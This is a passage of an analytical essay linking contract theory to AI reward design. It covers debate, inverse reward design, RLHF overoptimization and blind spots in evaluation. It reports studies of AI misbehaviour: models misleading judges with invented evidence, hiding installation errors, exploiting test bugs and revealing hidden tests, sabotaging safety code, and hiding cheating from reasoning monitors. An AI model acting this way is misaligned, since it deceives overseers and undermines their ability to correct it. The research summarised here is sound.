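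Honesty is the best strategy for each side in this protocol, whatever the other does. This avoids a weakness of Maskin's game, in which each party's best move depends on what it believes about the other. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) calls the failure of such games when information is slightly wrong the main negative result of its period. However, the guarantee covers only questions that Alice can break into claims without making the argument fragile. It also assumes that humans answer the simplest questions correctly, and experiments suggest that debate is most likely to fail at this step.

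### How well judges use debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, so over 40% of the final judgements were still wrong. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer.

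Weaker AI judges gave mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. Carro and colleagues also report on using debate for training. In one 2026 study, training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In another, debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

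Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when a critic is useful. One model solved a coding or logic problem and defended its answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a challenge can only help if the challenger has information the judge lacks and the judge can confirm it.

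On the irrelevance view, a designer has to find a competent judge instead of describing every situation. This may be easier, but the experiments do not show that competent judges are easy to find.

### How many wrong readings a reward permits

Segal, and Hart and Moore, found that contracts can become nearly worthless when there are very many possible goods and the parties will renegotiate. Their theorems do not apply directly to a designer who can rewrite a reward, but the number of ways to misread an objective still matters.

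Suppose each test during training has a 10% chance of exposing any given wrong reading of the reward. A particular wrong reading then has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of surviving 100 independent tests. If there are 1,000 wrong readings, probably none survives, but if there are a million, about 27 do. Another 66 tests would offset that increase, so a large number of wrong readings is manageable on its own. The serious cases are wrong readings that no test can expose because they differ from the right one only in situations that never arise in training.

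Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that the number of things to test grows quickly as systems gain tools. Each tool adds at least one aspect of quality, and so does each interacting pair of tools. If a fifth of all pairs interact, ten tools create at least 19 aspects and 100 tools create at least 1,090. A team that can check two aspects per tool covers everything with ten tools but at most 18% with 100. In their model, a system whose behaviour depends partly on its evaluation puts too little effort into the aspects that nobody checks.

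Wang and Huang claim that a single overall score does not help, because one number can control only one aspect, but this seems wrong. The designer's objective in their model is one number, a weighted sum of all the aspects, so a score that measured it accurately would give every aspect the right weight. The difficulty is in measuring it. Maskin and Tirole's contract also relies on the fact that payoffs can reflect a circumstance without naming it.

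LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, prefer implicitly learned principles to explicit rules. They argue that as a system gains more possible actions, the number of rules needed to approximate a principle such as "do no harm" may grow exponentially. They add that a system that maximises something within fixed rules tends to end up at the edge of what the rules allow, so a small drafting error can have large effects.

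Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make a more modest suggestion, based on Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's work on jobs with several tasks. When only some of what matters can be measured, it can be better to reward the measurable part less. For example, a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed if the reward for cooperating with other drivers is unreliable.

### A robot that doubts its instructions

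Models of unawareness deal with possibilities that never occurred to the designer. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot whose designer, Alice, expects it to cross only grass and dirt. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. After deployment, the robot comes to a patch of lava. Her reward assigns lava an arbitrary value, so the robot may drive into it.

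Their solution is for the robot to treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants, in light of the environment she had in mind when she wrote it. It considers many possible true rewards and gives each a probability:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w is a possible set of true weights on each kind of terrain, w̃ is the set Alice wrote, and P(w) is how likely w seemed beforehand. φ̃ is how much of each terrain the robot crosses on average in training when it follows w̃, and β is how good Alice is at designing rewards. Z(w) adjusts for how well other written rewards would have done. Since there is no lava in training, the weight on lava affects neither w·φ̃ nor Z(w). The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from Alice's reward, and it can recognise this gap.

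Suppose that each step costs 1, the direct route takes five steps and crosses one square of lava, and a detour takes nine steps. The robot thinks three values for the lava square equally likely:

| True value of the lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0, as Alice's reward implies | −5 | −9 |
| −20 | −25 | −9 |
| +10 | 5 | −9 |
| Average | −8.3 | −9 |
| Worst case | −25 | −9 |

A robot that maximised the average reward would still cross the lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. In their simulations, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. It also worked when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square. The method did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into grass, dirt or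 target. The robot had to find a weighted sum of the raw measurements that matched behaviour planned on the sorted terrain, and work out how uncertain those weights were.

If the unfamiliar square were worth +10, as a pot of gold might be, the cautious robot would still take the detour and lose 14. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will need to ask the designer about such cases.

The method also assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true reward, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes explicit. Alice is in much the same position as Maskin and Tirole's parties, who know what an outcome is worth to them but can't describe the outcome in advance.

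### When the right objective is not on the list

If the robot considered only the values 0 and −2 for the lava square, the worst case on the direct route would be −7, and it would drive into the lava. Doubt helps only if the robot considers the true objective or something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If the robot described terrain only by colour values and its reward had to be a weighted sum of them, probably no reward it could consider would represent what Alice wants.

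*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) makes the same criticism of inverse reward design and related methods that learn from demonstrations. These methods infer which objective on the list is correct without checking whether the list contains the correct one. The robot is like a person who is unsure which of the possibilities they have thought of is true and is unaware of any others.

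A robot in this position can learn the wrong lesson from good feedback. Dragan (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describes a person who pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther away from her. If distance from people is not among the features the robot considers, it attributes the push to something else and changes its behaviour in a way she did not intend. In the proposed remedy, the robot estimates how relevant a correction is to any objective it can represent, and learns less from corrections that fit badly. In a user study, this reduced unintended learning. The robot can then notice that something is missing without being able to identify it, like the parties in Tirole's model who know that they are unaware.

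The robot may also misjudge what options a person had. Suppose a shopper prefers cashews but buys peanuts because the cashews have sold out. A robot that assumes both were available will infer that she prefers peanuts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that, in the most extreme case, an error like this pushes the robot towards the opposite of the true reward. Other errors about the available options do no harm on average, so designers may be able to choose assumptions that fail safely.

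### How much to anticipate

No list of objectives is sure to be complete, so designers have to decide how long to keep adding to it. Tirole's model suggests searching for missing objectives until the expected savings no longer justify more effort. Buyers in his model search too much or too little because they split the gains with sellers. A designer does not split gains with a machine, so the problem is simpler if the designer also bears all the losses from a mistake.

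In the earlier example, where correcting a flaw later cost 56, the efficient chance of finding it first was 58%. If half of that later cost fell on users, a designer with the same search costs would stop searching at a 29% chance. If correcting the flaw later cost 96 or more, it would be worth searching until any flaw was sure to be found. Designers should therefore search hardest for mistakes they could not reverse, and users have reason to worry about mistakes the designer does not pay for.

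Designers can leave some decisions until later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare planned renegotiation of a contract with planned revision of a reward, and say that the designer has to weigh the risk of releasing a system now against the better information that would come with delay. A system that stops and asks makes waiting easier, because the designer only has to think about the situations that occur.

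Designers can also search in ways that take fewer resources. Elasky and colleagues found that a single independent critique gave nearly all the benefit of a debate, and that further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit. Wang and Huang propose ranking each aspect of quality by how strongly the system's incentives reflect it compared with its true importance, then monitoring the aspects with the largest distortions. This is a sensible way to use limited resources, but the ranking can include only aspects that somebody has already thought of.

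## Whether judging outcomes lets AI designers avoid describing situations

People can often recognise a good result that they could not have described beforehand. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this ability to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. A person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. Nobody wrote down which joints should move or when. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

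The strongest case for doing without descriptions is one where a person judges a robot's behavior after watching it. The parties in Maskin and Tirole's model have to forecast the value of actions they cannot describe. The person watching the robot has an easier job because she only has to judge what she has already seen. She also has no reason to lie about it, so nobody needs a system of fines to keep her honest.

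### From comparisons to a reward

The method runs three processes at the same time. The system acts and trains to score highly on a reward model, a person compares clips of what the system did, and a program fits the reward model to all the person's choices so far. Developers train language models in much the same way, using pairs of responses instead of clips.

The reward model gives each result a score, r. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that a person prefers result A to result B with probability

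P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A's score is higher by 1.

To fit the model, the program looks for the scores that make people's choices most likely. It does this by minimising a loss, which is the sum of −log P over all those choices. Suppose there are only two possible results, an accurate summary and an inaccurate one, and that people prefer the accurate one in 80 of 100 comparisons.

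| Score of accurate summary minus score of inaccurate one | Predicted share preferring the accurate summary | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3 |
| 1 | 73% | 51.3 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 50.0 |
| 3 | 95% | 64.9 |

The best fit is a difference of 1.39, so the program can give the accurate summary a score of 1.39 and the inaccurate one a score of 0.

Suppose the system initially produces each summary half the time. If developers trained it only to maximise its score, it would end up always producing the accurate one. They usually also penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. With a penalty of weight β, training multiplies the odds of the accurate summary by exp(1.39/β). The system would then produce that summary 80% of the time if β is 1, and 94% if β is 0.5.

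With 700 comparisons, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched the results of training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Their results on Atari games were more mixed. People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did, because the reward model scored the rest.

For a designer to replace descriptions with judgements like these, the judgements must cover the situations that matter, be accurate, and reflect everything that affects payoffs. The irrelevance theorem similarly assumes that the parties learn the state before they report it, that the message game leads them to report it truthfully, and that nothing relevant depends on a detail that leaves their preferences unchanged.

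### What a choice reveals

Even unlimited comparisons may not determine the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, found that judges who never make mistakes can reveal less than judges who sometimes do. Suppose three results are worth 0, 1 and 10. A perfect judge comparing any two of them always picks the better one, and would make the same choices if they were worth 0, 9 and 10. But a system choosing between the middle result and a coin toss between the other two should take the coin toss in the first case and the middle result in the second.

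The Bradley-Terry model assumes that judges make more mistakes when two results are closer in value, so the frequency of mistakes can be used to estimate how far apart the values are. This estimate depends heavily on people making exactly that pattern of mistakes. A safer method is to ask them to compare gambles, as Dekel and colleagues did with lotteries on a menu.

A different problem arises when the system can affect how long a task lasts. Suppose a robot gets −1 for every step it takes in a maze before it finds the exit. If the reward were +1 per step, the robot would do best by never leaving. Yet both rewards predict the same choices between clips of equal length, because adding 2 per step raises each clip's total by the same amount. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that the standard model of preferences cannot distinguish between such rewards.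 Designers can fix this by adding information about when the task should end, but only if they realise it is missing.

Comparisons also provide no information about events that could not happen during training. If those events become possible later, the system's reward for them depends on how the reward model happens to generalise, as with lava in the earlier example. Skalse and colleagues point out that no guarantee is possible when the situations a system can reach in use are very different from those it could reach in training.

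### Training past the judged examples

Training itself takes the system to results that nobody has judged, even if it never leaves its training environment. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the problem as optimisation changing where the reward model has to extrapolate.

Suppose a reward model is right about 999 of every 1,000 responses but gives its highest score to the remaining one, which is worthless. Someone who checks ten responses at random has a 1% chance of finding the mistake. A system that generates 5,000 responses and keeps the one with the highest score will almost certainly select a worthless one. This is why *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee good results after training. *Real-Time Aligned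 Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a real case in which a reward model had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect by using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. The researchers fitted a second reward model, the proxy, to its judgements and trained systems to score highly on the proxy. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. The pattern for this kind of training is

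R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain in the gold score, d measures how far the system has moved from its original behaviour, and α and β are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and its data. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, for illustration, the gain changes as follows:

| Distance from original behaviour | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 0 |
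| 10 | −1.51 |

Some newer methods train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. They still have the problem, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits them well.

More comparisons help, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the average improvement that comparisons can support:

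improvement ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is how much responses vary in quality, K is how far the system may move from its original behaviour, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. If every response is relevant and K is large, 1,000 comparisons allow an improvement of at most 3.9σ. A million comparisons raise the limit only to 5.4σ.

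The limit rises slowly, partly because in this model comparing two responses gives no information about a third that nobody has compared. Real reward models can generalise, but a curve of this shape still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, where a large reward model again stood in for people. Aouad and colleagues conclude that designers should let the system's distance from its original behaviour grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

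Designers can also keep collecting judgements as the system changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, a system playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. A person who saw those rallies could easily have marked them down. They concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly finds that even unlimited data from the original system may not lead to the best behaviour.

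These results fit the irrelevance view quite well. Nobody had to foresee endless rallies, provided someone was still judging when they appeared.

### Judges who approve wrong answers

Fresh judgements help only if they are right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for approval makes a language model more accurate or just more convincing. In one task, people had three minutes to decide whether the model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. In another, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

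| Task | Rise in approval after training | Judges' error rate before training | Judges' error rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model fitted to general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, with a reward model fitted to judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three cases. With the second reward model, judges accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after training, up from 41.0%. The trained model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In the programming task, judges usually wrote only two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed the judges' own tests and were harder to read.

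The models were small by current standards and the judges had little time, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems. But even with larger models and more time, a system would still gain whenever an honest judge made a mistake in its favour.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

A judge with plenty of time can still go wrong if she cannot see everything the system did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user, who sees only a log. If the log does not mention a program, the user cannot tell whether the assistant hid a failed installation or never tried to install the program.

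Suppose a successful installation is worth 8, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6 because it is harder to repair. Not trying is worth 0. Installation succeeds half the time, and every success appears in the log. If the log is silent, the user thinks there is a 20% chance that a hidden failure has occurred, so she values a silent log at −1.2.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as the user judges it |
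|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Does not try | 0 | −1.2 |

Training on her judgements teaches the assistant to hide errors. Being a little more suspicious would not prevent this, because hiding errors looks better to her unless she thinks that, when the log shows no errors, there is more than an 83% chance that a failure was hidden.

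Too much suspicion causes a different problem. If a successful installation normally leaves no message and the user assumes that silence means the assistant did nothing, she will reward it for filling the log with details she doesn't want to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard he has worked, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that when the system that looks best to the judge isn't the one that is best, it must either make her overestimate its work or give up real value to make a good impression. It may do both. (Their proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the judge.)

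Training with an exact model of the user's beliefs could correct some of these errors, but not all. In the example, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant had set errors to be hidden. If the user thinks both are equally likely, she values that log at 8 if each kind of success is worth 8 to her, but also if success is worth 2 with errors visible and 14 with errors hidden. Her choices would be the same in both cases, and a system that learned the second set of values would hide its errors. In general, if two reward functions have the same average under the judge's beliefs for everything she might observe, they will produce the same judgements, even with unlimited data.

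*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) relaxes the requirement to know the judge's beliefs exactly, but still requires a model of them. A designer using this approach has to describe what people believe about situations instead of the situations themselves, which could be just as difficult.

### Good scores from bad work

A program that scores results automatically has similar blind spots. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up (METR 2026). METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to reveal hidden tests and, in one task, extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

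| How METR treats attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do, and notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. The evaluation doesn't show how the model came to behave this way, but it shows how much a score can depend on facts missing from the result. A designer who judges only results loses evidence about how the system reached them, just as the employer lost evidence of effort when the contract could not mention the widget's colour.

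In Anthropic's 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those methods earned rewards. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as trying to sabotage code for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but misbehaved much less elsewhere.

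This last result is hard to reconcile with the view that only payoffs matter. The model earned reward for the same kind of cheating under both sets of instructions, but what it learned depended on how the instructions described the task.

### Rewarding steps or a written list

One remedy is to combine an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the final result (such as whether a program passes its tests), with a *process reward*, which depends on the steps the system took.

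Process rewards can reduce cheating that outcome rewards allow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied a system that first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. When they rewarded it for passing its own tests, it learned to write tests that were too easy. They then had an overseer score the tests by how useful they looked, and gave the system no credit at that step for passing them later. This reduced the cheating, but the overseer now had to predict which tests would be useful. That brings back some of the forecasting that judging outcomes was supposed to avoid.

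Steps are also difficult to judge. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports that it trained a model to reason by rewarding correct final answers. It had little success rewarding intermediate steps, because they were hard to define and check, and because a system can learn to exploit a model that scores them. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that a model penalised for reasoning openly about cheating eventually learned to cheat without mentioning it. METR accordingly approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against its models' written reasoning.

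Another option is a *rubric*, a written list of criteria for scoring a response. A rubric for medical advice might require the response to ask about allergies and to say when the patient should go to hospital. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, got better results by training on rubrics written for each prompt than by training on a single overall score from a model.

A list of criteria would add nothing if judges already knew what each response was worth, so the improvement suggests that they overlook things unless the list mentions them. Similarly, people pay more for insurance when the policy names the causes of loss. Even Christiano and colleagues gave their judges a sentence or two about each task. On one robotics task, real people's judgements were more useful than choices based on the true reward, apparently because the researchers told people to prefer a robot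 that was standing upright.

A rubric covers only what its author thought of, and a system can satisfy its wording without serving its purpose. So a rubric works best alongside an overall judgement that can take into account what the rubric leaves out.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans 2026) suggests keeping facts separate from preferences. Suppose missing a fault is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so an engineer should act on any warning with at least a 10% chance of being right. If the system has learned only whether to act, its output doesn't distinguish a 20% chance from an 80% chance. If the two errors later become equally bad, the engineer should act only above 50%, and she needs the original probabilities to tell which warnings qualify. Gans finds that, under certain conditions, training a system without preferences is at least as good as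 training it with them, provided people can apply their preferences correctly afterwards. This would help designers whose priorities change, though they still need the system to predict the facts that matter.

### Unforeseen situations and bad measurement

Some of these failures happened because nobody had judged the relevant behaviour, and others because the judge or the scoring program got it wrong.

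| Failure | Cause | What would have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Endless rallies in Pong | Unforeseen situation: nobody had judged this kind of play | Further judgements during training |
| High scores for apologies | Mostly an unforeseen situation: training sought out responses the reward model scored wrongly | Judgements of the new responses |
| Persuasive wrong answers | Bad measurement: judges saw the answers and approved them | More time or expertise |
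| Hidden installation errors | Bad measurement: judges could not see the failure | Access to the full record |
| Exploited bugs in tests | Both: nobody foresaw the particular bug, and the test counted the result as a success | An inspection of how the system got the result |

Economists distinguish indescribable facts from unverifiable ones. A designer can cope with an indescribable situation by judging it when it arises. But if the judge cannot tell good work from bad, neither judging the outcome nor describing the situation in advance solves the problem. A rule against hiding errors, for example, has little effect if nobody can detect hidden errors. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a repair shop that pays mechanics for each completed repair, which encourages them to recommend unnecessary ones. The owner can easily foresee this but has no cheap way to measure whether a diagnosis was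 honest.

Judging outcomes lets designers avoid describing many situations, as long as someone can see what happened and evaluate it correctly before the system causes serious harm. The last condition is easy to meet when a system is learning to do a backflip in a simulator. When a system controls real equipment, the first bad outcome may be irreversible, so its designers would have to anticipate the danger or find it in a simulation.
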